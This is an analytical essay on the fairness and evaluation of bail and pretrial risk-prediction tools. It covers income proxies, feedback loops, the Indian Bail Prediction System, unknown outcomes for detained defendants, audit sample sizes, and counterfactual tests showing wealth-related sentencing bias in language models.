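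Calibration is also a weak guarantee. If a tool gave everyone their group's average risk of missing court, say 40% for group A and 30% for group B, it would be calibrated within both groups. Yet it would give the same score to two people in the same group when one had never missed a court date and the other had missed them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem that the philosopher Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness": poor people who would behave well often lack the features that would show it. The labourer, for example, would come back to court but has no payslip to prove that he is settled.

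Hedden concludes that the best remedy is sometimes to change social conditions or the decisions people base on the algorithm, rather than the algorithm itself. This seems right for money bail. If 60% of poorer defendants cannot pay, lowering bail amounts would help them more than any change to the scores.

Accurate data can also reflect a past injustice, as when someone has a criminal record because they pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The philosopher Hellman calls basing new decisions on such facts "compounding injustice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, compounding injustice is a reason against acting on those facts, though other reasons can outweigh it. A judge might reasonably decide that a record of violence still matters, but giving the same weight to a minor conviction that someone accepted in order to get home is harder to justify.

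*algorithmic fairness category error*, an essay on the Princeton computer science site, points out that besides objecting to gaps between groups, a critic of pretrial prediction can also object that the state fails to give any defendant what it owes them. If it is wrong to jail people because they cannot raise 10,000 rupees, it is still wrong when 60% of each group is jailed for that reason.

### Deleting income

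If a forecast uses income unfairly, an obvious response is to remove income from the inputs. How much this achieves depends on what remains.

In the earlier example of 2,000 defendants, 60% of the poorer group and 10% of the better-off group are detained. In this version, 900 of the poorer people live in the east of the city and 100 in the west, while 100 of the better-off people live in the east and 900 in the west. The developer deletes income from the model but keeps the address. Because 550 of the 1,000 people in the east are detained, and 150 of the 1,000 in the west, the model forecasts 55% for the east and 15% for the west. The developer then adds the type of lawyer. In each half of the city, 90% of the poorer people and 10% of the better-off people use legal aid.

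| What the model uses | Average forecast, poorer group | Average forecast, better-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Address | 51% | 19% | 32 points |
| Address and type of lawyer | 54.5% | 15.5% | 39 points |
| None of these | 35% | 35% | None |

After income is deleted from the inputs, address alone restores almost two-thirds of the gap, and address and type of lawyer together restore more than three-quarters. A few more inputs, such as occupation or the name of a school, would restore almost all of it.

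Using the address also introduces new errors. A hundred better-off people in the east get a 55% forecast of detention when their real chance is 10%. A hundred poorer people in the west get a 15% forecast when their real chance is 60%, and they are the people who most need a warning to find a surety.

If the model has no proxies, deletion closes the gap in the forecasts. Whether this is an improvement again depends on the target. As a forecast of detention, 35% for everyone is much less accurate than 60% and 10%, and just as many poor people stay in jail. As a forecast of missing court, where the true figure is 10% for everyone, 35% is too high, but the mean squared error falls from about 0.22 to 0.15. Training the model on reliable court attendance data would be better still, if such data existed.

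Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Leaving out an input generally improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the real one, or the reverse. Neighbourhood can meet this condition. Suppose two men each have two arrests, and police catch one offence in two where the first man lives but one in four where the second man lives. The first man has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. Heavy policing still makes the first man more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will rate him as the greater risk if neighbourhood is one of its inputs. Without neighbourhood, it would rate the two men equally, which is closer to the truth.

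The rule holds here only if neighbourhood has little effect on offending itself. Nobody observes all offending, so a developer cannot simply test that assumption on the records and has to defend it with knowledge of local policing. The common advice to give a model every available input is therefore unsafe for risk prediction, but less of a problem for forecasting detention, which courts and jails can record accurately.

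Deciding what counts as a proxy is also difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several accounts, mostly with examples about race and sex. On one, an input is a proxy if it overlaps closely with the protected trait. On another, it is a proxy only if it has no predictive value apart from that overlap. An address would not be a proxy on this second account, because a long bus journey makes it harder to get to court whatever a person earns. On a third, the answer depends on whether past injustice produced the overlap, as housing discrimination did for race and postcode in the United States. A developer could account for the bus journey by entering the travel time to court instead of the district. Travel time would still carry some information about income, but probably less.

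A link between the type of lawyer and the outcome is also hard to interpret. Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, notes that a lawyer's name may predict success because that lawyer accepts only strong cases. A model that uses the name might be picking up the merits of the case, the client's money or the lawyer's skill. A forecast that falls when a defendant switches to legal aid therefore does not show that legal aid would hurt that defendant.

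Deleting income data can also hide a gap in error rates between poorer and better-off defendants. If the developer never collects income, an auditor cannot calculate those rates, and the developer can truthfully say that the model does not use income. In the example, the auditor would see a reasonable-looking difference between east and west. It would be safer to keep income out of the model but store it separately for auditors. However, this reduces privacy, and a poor defendant may have good reason not to want the state to hold another fact about him.

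### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far the forecasts have left the outcomes alone. In practice people act on forecasts, and their actions become the next set of records.

A hypothetical court deals with 1,000 labourers a year. Its judges grant half of all bail applications, and everyone who gets bail can pay. In the first year 800 labourers apply, 400 are released and 600 stay in jail. A tool trained on that year's cases gives labourers a 60% chance of detention. The next year, 100 labourers who would have applied see that figure and don't. Now 700 apply, 350 are released and 650 stay in jail, so when the developer retrains the tool, its prediction rises to 65%. If that figure deters another 100, the next retraining raises it to 70%.

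The judges did not change, and every applicant had a 50% chance throughout. The tool alone widened the gap, yet an auditor would find its forecasts only five points too optimistic each year.

Raji and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each thing a person might do. The tool would then show a labourer that he has a 50% chance of release if he applies and none if he does not, which is much more useful to him than a forecast of 60%. These figures are hard to produce because people who apply may differ from people who do not. The developer would need a fair comparison between the two groups, like the one provided by the random assignment of judges in the American detention studies.

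Feedback can also make forecasts too pessimistic. If a government starts paying sureties for poor prisoners, more of them will go home, but a model trained on earlier cases will keep predicting the old, higher risk of staying in jail. Raji and colleagues use the existing term "zombie predictions" for such forecasts. A labourer who trusts one may give up even though the new money would have got him out.

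*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) discusses a model that sorted offenders by their risk of reoffending, using 34 inputs that included two forms of postcode. The worry is that police will watch people in "high risk" areas more closely and so record more offences there, making those areas look even riskier. Oswald and colleagues, whose paper it discusses, argue that in a random forest no single input such as postcode can determine the whole result. This is only partly reassuring, because several inputs can carry the same information, as address and type of lawyer did above.

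A change in behaviour can sometimes remove the conflict between fairness measures. The impossibility results take the outcome rates, such as 40% and 30%, as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let people respond to the consequences of a classification. Their scheme has two stages:

1. The designer partly randomises the classifications so that both groups have the same error rates.
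2. The designer then changes what a classification costs or earns people in each group until both groups behave alike.

Once the outcome rates are equal, calibration and equal error rates no longer conflict. However, two people with the same classification may face different consequences because they belong to different groups. Some institutions already accept this, for example when they scale fines to income. The scheme also assumes that people can choose the outcome. A defendant can often decide whether to attend court, at least if he can get there, but no incentive will let the labourer pay a surety he does not have. Paying the labourer's bus fare might help equalise attendance without threatening anyone.

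### Claims that never reach a court

Alexander describes how predictions could feed back into the law itself. The chapter is about civil litigation in the United States, though Alexander thinks much of it could apply to criminal cases. Lawyers choose clients partly by their chance of winning. If lawyers take that chance from a model trained on past cases, they will tend to refuse people with types of claims that have lost before or have never been tried. Judges then see fewer such claims and have fewer opportunities to change the law. The next model is trained on cases that earlier predictions helped to select.

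Alexander's main example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. A woman sought child support from her former partner, also a woman, for twins she had conceived during their relationship. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The court reasoned by analogy from disputes about other unusual families and ordered the former partner to pay. Alexander expects a prediction tool would have given the claim a very low chance of success. A lawyer who relied on it might have turned the mother away, and the rule that went on to help other families might have come much later or not at all.

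Alexander thought that software reasoned by analogy too poorly to foresee the ruling. Current language models do so far better, so that part of Alexander's argument is out of date. But even a tool that analysed the legal argument perfectly could correctly report that claims with no precedent usually fail, and a lawyer who wants to avoid losing would still refuse the case.

Lawyers can also steer away from hard-to-prove claims without any software. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were pessimistic about discrimination claims and were moving towards wage disputes, which are easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. This makes it believable that predictive software could have the same effect, but it also means that the software should be compared with lawyers' existing guesses, which may be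 just as conservative and are harder to inspect.

The best reply, much of it from Alexander, is that good forecasts could bring more cases to court. Uncertainty makes legal help expensive, and a cheap estimate might let a lawyer help more people or let someone proceed without a lawyer. A firm with reliable forecasts could take mostly cases it is likely to win and use the income to take risks on unusual claims. It might also use a model to search for kinds of claim that other lawyers overlook. Alexander gives the example of Gregg Shavitz, a Florida injury lawyer who found by accident that his clients had unpaid wage claims and built one of the busiest wage practices in the country.

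Alexander treats the balance between these effects as an empirical question and, as of 2023, knew of no study of how prediction tools affect which clients lawyers accept. The reply seems strongest for firms that earn money from winning. It is weaker for the labourer's legal aid lawyer, who earns no surplus from easy cases to spend on hard ones. If that lawyer has too many clients and a list of their scores, they may take the clients with the highest scores first.

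Alexander suggests training models more heavily on novel claims that succeeded and never refusing a client on a score alone. Government lawyers could also take the kinds of cases that private lawyers abandon. A legal aid office might go further and accept a small, random share of low-scoring bail cases. Some of those clients would probably go home, and the office would learn whether the low scores were right.

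## Testing bail predictions against past cases

Developers usually test a forecasting tool by running it on old cases with the results hidden and counting how often it gets them right. This works fairly well for decision predictions because courts record whether they granted bail. It works much less well for risk predictions because nobody can tell whether a defendant held in jail throughout the case would have come to court if released. Even a decision prediction's score can mislead if nobody compares it with a simple rule's score or checks which defendants are missing from the old cases.

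### Building the Indian Bail Prediction System

Srivastava and colleagues built the Indian Bail Prediction System (IBPS) from a database of 927,897 bail cases in 15 High Courts. The database comes from DAKSH, an Indian civil society organisation that works on court reform. They chose five of the courts: Bombay, Kerala, Allahabad, Chhattisgarh and Jharkhand. Then:

1. They downloaded about 209,000 judgments from the official court portal.
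2. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, read each judgment and filled in a form. The form covers the type of application, the defendant's age, health and criminal record, the laws involved, the incident, the arguments on each side, the outcome, the bail conditions, the judge's reasons and the dates.
3. They dropped judgments that lacked the facts, laws, reasons or outcome, which left 150,430.
4. They used 120,345 of these for training, kept 15,042 for checking the model during development, and set aside 15,043 for testing.
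5. They fine-tuned two copies of Phi-4, meaning that they trained it further on these cases. One copy saw only the case facts. The other also saw the text of the relevant laws.
6. They tested both copies and the original model, with and without the text of the laws in the question.

| Version of Phi-4 | Accuracy, facts only in the question | Accuracy, facts and laws in the question |
|---|---|---|
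| Original | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned on facts | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned on facts and laws | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped. Adding the laws to the question made the original model worse, and Srivastava and colleagues suspect that the long provisions interfered with its predictions. Phi-4 is a small model by current standards, so its score of 0.47 is a poor guide to how well today's best models could do without fine-tuning.

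The form has weaknesses that the scores do not reflect. Only 34.2% of the judgments gave a usable age, and only 28.6% gave an arrest date. The only options for criminal record are "no" and "some", so the language model probably entered "no" for many people whose judgments do not mention a record.

The other, more serious weakness is that the facts come from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding. A judge who has decided to refuse bail may describe the incident in graver terms or spend more words on the prosecution's arguments, and a model can learn to predict the outcome from these differences. Before his hearing, the labourer has only the police account and his own, so the model may be less accurate for him than it was on finished judgments.

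### Is 0.79 a good score?

In these five courts, judges granted 76.7% of applications for regular bail and 72.9% of applications for anticipatory bail, which a person requests before arrest. About 1% of cases were requests to cancel bail, and judges left bail in place in 60.7% of them. A rule that always predicts the outcome in the defendant's favour would therefore be right about 75% of the time. The best version of the IBPS scores 4 or 5 percentage points higher than this rule, and the other five scores in the table are lower than the rule's.

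This comparison depends on which cases the researchers scored, and they do not state which of their two test sets produced the 0.79. One is the 15,043 judgments, and the other is a separate set of 100 whose details three legal experts recorded by hand.

- If it was the large set, chance accounts for less than one point either way, so the lead over the simple rule is small but real.
- If it was the expert set, the simple rule would score lower, because that set is balanced across the three types of application. With equal numbers of each, the rule would be right about 70% of the time and the lead would be 9 points. But with only 100 cases, the 95% range around 0.79 runs from about 70% to 86%, so the true lead could be close to zero.

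Most single facts do not improve on the simple rule. People with a criminal record got bail in 50.8% of cases, and people accused of rape in 62.4%, so "granted" is still the better guess for both. A few laws are exceptions, with grant rates below 20%. A short rule that answers "refused" for those laws and "granted" for everything else might come closer to matching the IBPS, but Srivastava and colleagues do not test one.

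The model's average recall is 0.74, where recall is the share of cases with a given outcome that the model identifies. This appears to be an average over the different outcomes, because the F1 score reported with it is too low for a single outcome. The simple rule finds every grant and no refusals, so its average recall could not be above 0.50. Accuracy alone therefore understates the model's performance in one respect, because the model seems to recognise many of the refusals, which are the cases a legal aid lawyer most needs to know about.

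The chatbot built on this work also shows a confidence score, which Patel and colleagues say comes from the probability that the language model outputs a 1 for "granted" or a 0 for "denied". Neither account of the system reports whether these scores are calibrated. The two accounts also describe different training. The project page mentions 15,000 cases and a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, so the 0.79 may not apply to the chatbot.

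The system also predicts bail conditions. The researchers score these by how closely they resemble the real conditions in wording and meaning, which misses what matters most to the labourer, the size of the surety. A prediction with a surety ten times too high could share nearly every word with the real order.

### Who is missing from the judgments

Even a perfect score on these judgments would leave open how the system performs for most people in jail awaiting trial. The data omit:

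- People whose cases never reached a High Court. Most bail hearings take place in lower courts, and Surendranath and Andrew link India's excessive pretrial detention to the practices of trial courts. For regular bail, the labourer would usually appear in this dataset only if a lower court had refused him and someone had then taken his case further.
- People whose orders are unavailable or give no facts. Of about 350,000 cases for which the researchers processed records, roughly 100,000 had no judgment text on the portal. They discarded others because the order only granted or refused bail. If hurried hearings produce short orders, these people may be poorer than average, but nobody has checked.
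- People whose judgments are not in English.
- People accused together with others, since the system handles one defendant at a time.

The dataset has none of the four socio-economic inputs, so nobody can use it to calculate whether the IBPS makes more mistakes about labourers than about graduates.

The missing courts could make a large difference. In a sample of 10,000 bail cases from Uttar Pradesh, courts granted bail in only 36%. The accuracy of always predicting "granted" would fall from 75% to 36% there, and a model trained on High Court judgments would probably also predict bail far too often.

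### Fairness tests on Indian bail models

That sample comes from an early study of religious bias. In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) reduced each Hindi-language case to five keywords and two crime categories. They trained a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests, to predict bail from these seven items. Then they swapped Hindu names for Muslim names, and vice versa, in cases where a name was among the keywords.

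If names made no difference, the predicted chance of refusal would stay the same when the name changed. The overall gap was 0.237 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was small for drug cases (0.054) and murder (0.071) but large for dowry cases (0.38) and theft (0.48). In murder cases, a Hindu name more often turned a predicted refusal into a grant, while the reverse was more common in dowry cases. The detailed counts cover only 11 murder cases and three dowry cases.

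Girhepuje and colleagues stress that their result is not evidence of bias among judges. Uttar Pradesh has a Hindu majority, so the tree had fewer Muslim cases to learn from. The tree was also crude. It described each case with seven items, one of which was a name, so the name could easily change the result. The paper gives no accuracy figure for it. The study showed that a bail model can learn to treat a name as evidence, but 0.237 is not an estimate of the bias in any current tool.

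Later work has used richer data, but still without income or literacy. *IndianBailJudgments-1200* (Deshmukh and Kamble, 2025) is a dataset of 1,200 bail judgments with more than 20 pieces of information about each, including gender, region and a flag for possible judicial bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the information, and people with legal training checked 150 of the cases. The dataset has roughly equal numbers of grants and refusals, which makes training easier, but a model trained on it would learn a grant rate different from that of the courts.

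In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small models that accept both pictures and text. They took case descriptions from the same Hindi collection that Girhepuje and colleagues used, translated them into English, and paired them with photographs of prisoners in Illinois. The models predicted bail poorly for every combination of race and gender. They were also highly confident in about 68% of the cases where they wrongly refused bail, which is a good reason not to trust an untested confidence score like the one in the IBPS chatbot.

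The pairing of photographs with cases is artificial, and American racial categories have little to do with how an Indian court might see a labourer. Supplying similar past cases and fine-tuning the models improved the results substantially. Basu and colleagues masked the photographs during fine-tuning so that the models would learn only from the facts. A court could get much of the same protection by not giving the model a photograph.

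### When the outcome is unknown

Researchers cannot tell from past cases whether defendants who were refused bail would have appeared in court if released, and a bigger or better-labelled collection of judgments would not solve this problem. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, trained models to predict failures to appear, using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8% of the defendants failed to appear. Among those refused bail, the rate was 0.01%, and the few who failed to appear had typically escaped or died.

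The people in jail came to court because guards brought them, so they were not necessarily more reliable. Their attendance is an indeterminate label, a recorded outcome that does not show what would have happened if they had been free. Steging and Zbiegień put people who had paid none or only part of their bail in the same category. About 99.3% of them came to court, but most of them were in jail too. The outcome is clear for people who paid and went home, because it shows whether they came to court once free.

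A developer must decide how to handle the indeterminate cases, and Steging and Zbiegień compare five options. The earlier example of 2,000 defendants shows how much the choice can matter. In that example, 60% of the poorer group and 10% of the better-off group cannot pay bail, and 10% of each group would miss court if released. The table gives the rate of missed court dates that a model would learn.

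| Treatment of people in jail | What it assumes | Poorer group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would have come to court anyway | 4% | 9% |
| Record a failure to appear | They would all have missed court | 64% | 19% |
| Leave them out | They resemble the people who went home | 10% | 10% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The records contain everything that affected release | 10% | 10% |
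| Fill in the outcome from similar released people | The records show who is really similar | 4% to 10% | 9% to 10% |

The last row gives a range because the result depends on how the method combines the similar cases. Averaging them would give 10%. A majority vote would mark almost everyone in jail as attending court, because most released people attend.

A developer can use the same court records to make poorer defendants look safer than better-off ones, far riskier, or equally reliable. Leaving people out gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that ability to pay is unrelated to reliability. If people who cannot raise bail also struggle to pay for the bus, the last three treatments could all underestimate the poorer group's risk.

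Steging and Zbiegień applied each treatment to three kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. They then compared the predictions on 18,147 test cases using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the predictions in one set would have to move, on average, to match the spread of those in another. Changing the treatment moved the predictions more than changing the kind of model did. Deciding how to handle people in jail therefore deserves more of a developer's time than choosing a model.

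Giving extra weight to some released people produced almost the same results as leaving out the people in jail. There may have been little bias to correct, or the recorded facts may not explain who was released, in which case the weights cannot correct any bias.

None of the models predicted well. On the cases with known outcomes, they scored about 10 to 11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because a rule that predicts everyone will attend is right 96.2% of the time but identifies nobody who needs a reminder. Steging and Zbiegień wanted to compare treatments and say they were not trying to build the best possible predictor.

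Anyone who copies their training method for a working tool would also have to adjust the scores. They trained on sets with equal numbers of people who attended and people who did not, a common technique for rare outcomes. Suppose that a model trained this way with the recorded outcomes gives someone a score of 80%, and that the score is calibrated for the balanced set. The odds of missing court there are 4 to 1. In the real population, where 3.8% miss court,

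odds = 4 × (3.8 ÷ 96.2) = 0.16, which is a chance of about 14%.

A judge who saw the unadjusted 80% would be badly misled.

### How unpaid bail brings in poverty

The type of lawyer and the most serious charge were among the three most useful inputs under all five treatments. The ranking is based on how much the XGBoost model's predictions improve when it sorts people by each input. It does not show whether clients of private lawyers got lower scores, but a risk score that relies on the type of lawyer may partly measure what the defendant can afford. Steging and Zbiegień kept race and sex as inputs, arguing that removing them would only shift their influence to proxies.

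Poverty also affects the outcomes themselves. Steging and Zbiegień cite an estimate that about a third of people in pretrial detention in the United States could not pay money bail. They acknowledge that treating unpaid bail like a refusal is debatable, since the judge technically granted release. Calling the outcome unknown seems right in either case.

Recording detained defendants as failures to appear is much harder to defend. A judge who offers to release someone for $500 has not concluded that they are likely to flee, which is the only argument for recording them this way. If the defendant does not have $500, the developer records them as having absconded when they were only unable to pay. The next model trained on that record will then rate similar people as high-risk.

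The people with unknown outcomes are not a random selection by race either. Williams (2021), in *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, studied 50 judges in two Pennsylvania counties and found that all of them were more likely to require cash bail from Black defendants than from white defendants with the same estimated chance of skipping court. Leaving out people who did not pay would therefore tend to remove more poor Black defendants than a developer might expect.

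### Narrowing the range

Steging and Zbiegień suggest that the first two treatments in the table could serve as lower and upper bounds. In the example, the poorer group's rate would then lie between 4% and 64%. This range accurately reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be useful to a judge.

Differences between judges can narrow the range of possible outcomes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses these differences to calculate bounds on the misconduct that would follow if New York City courts released everyone.

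The paper counts people as released if they went home without conditions or after paying bail, and as detained otherwise. The bounds therefore have to cover the behaviour of people who could not pay.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) go further and produce a single estimate in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. New York, like Philadelphia, assigns bail judges almost at random. Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants find that 12% of those released miss court or get arrested again. For judges who release 80%, the figure is 13%, and for those who release 90%, it is 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 15%. This last step is still a guess about people whom even lenient judges detain, but it is a much smaller guess than assuming jailed defendants are like released ones.

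The method also estimates how misconduct relates to each input, and this allows a fairness test. For each input, Arnold and colleagues compare Black and white defendants who are equally likely to misbehave if released. They multiply the difference by the input's weight in the model and add up the results:

gap in scores = sum of (difference in the input × weight of the input).

If Black defendants average half a prior conviction more than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, prior convictions add 2 points to the gap between the two groups' scores. In the New York data, a conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white defendants. Subtracting the average difference between equally risky Black and white defendants from each input before training removed this gap. This step and the correction for unseen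 outcomes together reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%.

This does not contradict the impossibility results. Arnold and colleagues accept that their model will generally still be unfair by some other definition, and the gain in accuracy comes from correcting for outcomes missing from the conventional model's data. A developer could do the same for income if the courts recorded income and assigned judges at random.

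When judges are not assigned at random, experts can estimate the missing outcomes. Similarly, when doctors withdraw life support from a cardiac arrest patient they expect not to recover, they never find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores models against known outcomes where they exist and against expert guesses for the other patients, and keeps the two results separate. Experienced defence lawyers and judges could make such guesses about bail. However, if they distrust people without payslips, their guesses would bias the test against those people.

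*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a critique of tools that predict rare violence, argues that this is less of a problem. It says that a judge needs to know how likely a person is to be violent if released, and that the records of released people are evidence of that. It also argues that if people in jail are far more dangerous than people outside, judges are already identifying them without a tool. If a tool cannot beat judges on released people, where anyone can check its predictions, the paper argues that there is little reason to trust it on people in jail.

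The second half of the dilemma is a fair challenge to any developer. The first half assumes that judges choose who stays in jail, which is only partly true under money bail, where some people stay in jail because they cannot pay. A tool's errors about these people could be very different from its errors about people whom a judge thought dangerous.

### How few cases a subgroup may contain

Even a large test set can contain very few people like the labourer. About 690 of the 18,147 Pennsylvania test cases, or 3.8%, ended in a failure to appear. Suppose that 2% of the defendants are low-paid workers who cannot read and live far from the court, and that they miss court at the same rate as everyone else. The test set would then include 363 such workers, about 14 of whom would have failed to appear.

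If the tool gave a low score to 7 of those 14, its false negative rate for the group would be 50%. With so few people, the 95% range would run from about 27% to 73%, compared with about 46% to 54% for the same rate across the whole test set. An auditor therefore could not tell whether the tool works much better or much worse for the labourer's group than for others.

The false positive rate is measured among people who came to court. The group includes 349 of them, but if 218 came from jail, only 131 came on their own. A false positive rate of 30% among those 131 has an uncertainty range of about 23% to 38%.

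To measure the group's false negative rate to within 5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 384 group members who failed to appear. A random sample of all cases would need to include about half a million to contain that many. If the auditor sampled only from the group, about 10,000 cases would be enough.

Predictions of bail decisions are easier to audit than predictions of missed court dates, because refusals of bail are more common. If 2% of the 15,043 Indian test judgments concerned people in this group, there would be about 300 judgments, including about 75 refusals. That would be enough to estimate the error rate among refusals to within about 11 percentage points. At the same 2% rate, the expert set of 100 would contain two people from the group.

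### An order for testing a bail predictor

In a report for the United Nations Development Programme, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab (2026) propose a general framework for Indian courts deciding whether to adopt an AI tool. The framework has four assessments: whether the court is ready, what harm the use could do, whether the tool is technically sound, and how it performs after adoption. They list bail among the matters where errors can do severe and even irreversible harm. They say that Indian courts do not currently use predictive systems for judicial decisions, and they recommend confining AI to assistive work.

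For a high-risk tool, the framework advises a court to proceed only if the technical assessment gives a score of at least 60%. If harm is certain whatever the safeguards, the court should not use the tool. The 60% is a score on a questionnaire and has nothing to do with the accuracy of predictions. A total score also carries the risk that good paperwork makes up for weak bias testing. The framework asks vendors to propose the thresholds their own tools must meet, so a court considering a bail predictor would still need tests of its own. A sensible order is:

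1. Define the target and the user. A legal aid office that wants to find people who need a surety should forecast who will still be in jail a week after a court grants bail. "Release" needs an equally careful definition. In the Utah trial analysed by *Triage Score* (2026), it means that the judge required no cash bail, and a defendant could still stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold.

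2. Compare the tool with simple baselines. These should include the most common outcome, a short rule based on the charge, and whatever the office does now. Under the Indian scheme for poor prisoners, jails are already supposed to report anyone still inside seven days after getting bail. That needs a list rather than a forecast, and DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab warn courts against assuming that AI is the answer before considering alternatives.

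3. Test on later years and unseen districts. Steging and Zbiegień split their cases at random and assumed that changes over time were negligible, although their data run into the first months of the pandemic. In India, the new criminal codes have changed the section numbers that a model like the IBPS learned from older judgments. A random split of old cases would not reveal whether the model can cope. Applications by people accused in the same incident should also stay together, so that a model cannot learn one person's result in training and use it to predict a co-accused's in the test.

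4. Report calibration and error rates by income, literacy and place, with the uncertainty around each figure. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab mention techniques that stop a tool from learning from sensitive facts such as caste. A court can use these and still give auditors the facts separately.

5. Vary the treatment of unknown outcomes. If a labourer's risk score is low under one defensible assumption and high under another, the developer should show the range or give no score. Decision predictions have a smaller version of this problem, because nobody knows what a court would have decided for people who never applied.

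6. Run the tool silently on live cases. Staff enter the facts available before each hearing, and the system stores a forecast that nobody involved in the case can see. This tests the tool on police papers and interviews rather than finished judgments, and the forecasts cannot influence the results. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab recommend trials in a closed environment with representative dummy data, which can expose faults in the software but not whether it predicts real decisions.

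7. Run a trial that measures outcomes for defendants. Researchers have already run randomised trials of risk scores with judges in Wisconsin and Utah. For a legal aid tool, a random half of the offices could receive forecasts while the others work as usual. The researchers would then compare how many people apply for bail, how many days they spend in jail and whether they keep their jobs. The trial should include enough people like the labourer to measure the effect on them separately, because an improvement in the average could come entirely from people like the graduate.

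## Changing one fact about the defendant: tests on language models

A collection of past cases may include only a few people like the labourer, but a researcher testing a language model can write him into every case. In a counterfactual test, the researcher gives the model the same case twice with one fact changed, such as whether the defendant has any savings, and compares the answers. Apart from chance, only the changed fact can explain a difference. Court records almost never allow such a clean comparison.

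In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this test on prison sentences in China, not on bail. They varied the defendant's wealth, schooling, occupation and place of registration.

### How the JudiFair test works

Hu and colleagues built their dataset, JudiFair, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total. The attributes describe the defendant, the victim, the lawyers, the judge or the procedure. For each value, they wrote a short statement, such as "Defendant has no savings", and combined it with the facts of every case, which makes 177,100 versions. They excluded cases where Chinese law makes the attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

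Hu and colleagues told 16 language models to act as a judge and reply with only the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. Fifteen of the models ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the replies. The researchers then calculated three measures.

Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the attribute changes. It ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B, with a median of 17.3%. Some of this inconsistency is noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0. At temperature 1, which allows more randomness, inconsistency was above 50% in 11 of 13 models. To separate noise from the effect of the attribute, a tester would have to run identical cases several times and measure how often the answer changes.

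Bias is a shift in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimate it with a regression:

ln(months + 1) = baseline for the case + effect of the attribute + error.

Each case has its own baseline, so the calculation compares it only with other versions of itself. Suppose a model sentences a defendant with a million yuan in savings to 12, 40 and 100 months in three cases, and the same defendant without savings to 11, 38 and 95 months. The differences in the logarithms average −0.06, so having no savings shortens the sentence by about 6%.

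With so many attributes, some will seem to matter by luck. Hu and colleagues call an effect significant if luck alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. They test 96 effects per model, so luck should produce about 10 significant ones. The probability of getting at least *k* by luck is

P = Σ C(96, *l*) × 0.1^*l* × 0.9^(96 − *l*), summed from *l* = *k* to 96.

LFM 40B had 12, which could easily be luck (P = 0.25). The other 14 models had more than luck would explain, including Phi 4, which had 39. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the formula assumes that the effects are independent, and they all come from the same judgments. Even so, 39 is far more than the 10 expected by chance.

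The third measure is unequal error, which Hu and colleagues call imbalanced inaccuracy. A model has unequal error if its sentences are further from the real judges' sentences for one group than for another. In their invented example, judges give both men and women 150 months, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, but its error is 50 months for both groups.

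Phi 4's error was 2.3 months smaller for defendants with no savings than for those with a million yuan, and 1.0 month larger for people registered in another province. These are differences in error, not in sentence length. They are hard to interpret because the judge sentenced only the original defendant, and nobody knows what a richer or poorer one would have received. If a model's sentences are usually too long, anything that shortens them will also reduce its error.

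### Effects of wealth, schooling, occupation and registration

The table converts the effects on sentence length into percentages. A dash means that the paper's appendix lists no significant effect.

| Model | No savings, compared with a million yuan | Schooling below high school | Farmer or unemployed, compared with worker | Registered in another province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −5% | – | – | +1% |
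| GLM 4 Flash | −11% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −2% | +2% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | – | Farmer +1% | −2% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | −5% | – | Farmer −2% | – |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | −6% | – | Farmer −3%, unemployed −3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | Unemployed −5% | – |
| Phi 4 | −6% | – | – | +1% |
| LFM 7B | +8% | – | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | −5% | – | – | −2% |
| Mistral NeMo | −12% | – | – | – |
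| DeepSeek R1 32B | – | – | – | – |

Wealth has the clearest effect. Hu and colleagues report that it mattered in 10 of 13 models, and their appendix gives the size of the effect for nine of them. Eight of the nine gave shorter sentences to defendants with no savings. For Phi 4, the difference would be a little under four months on a five-year sentence.

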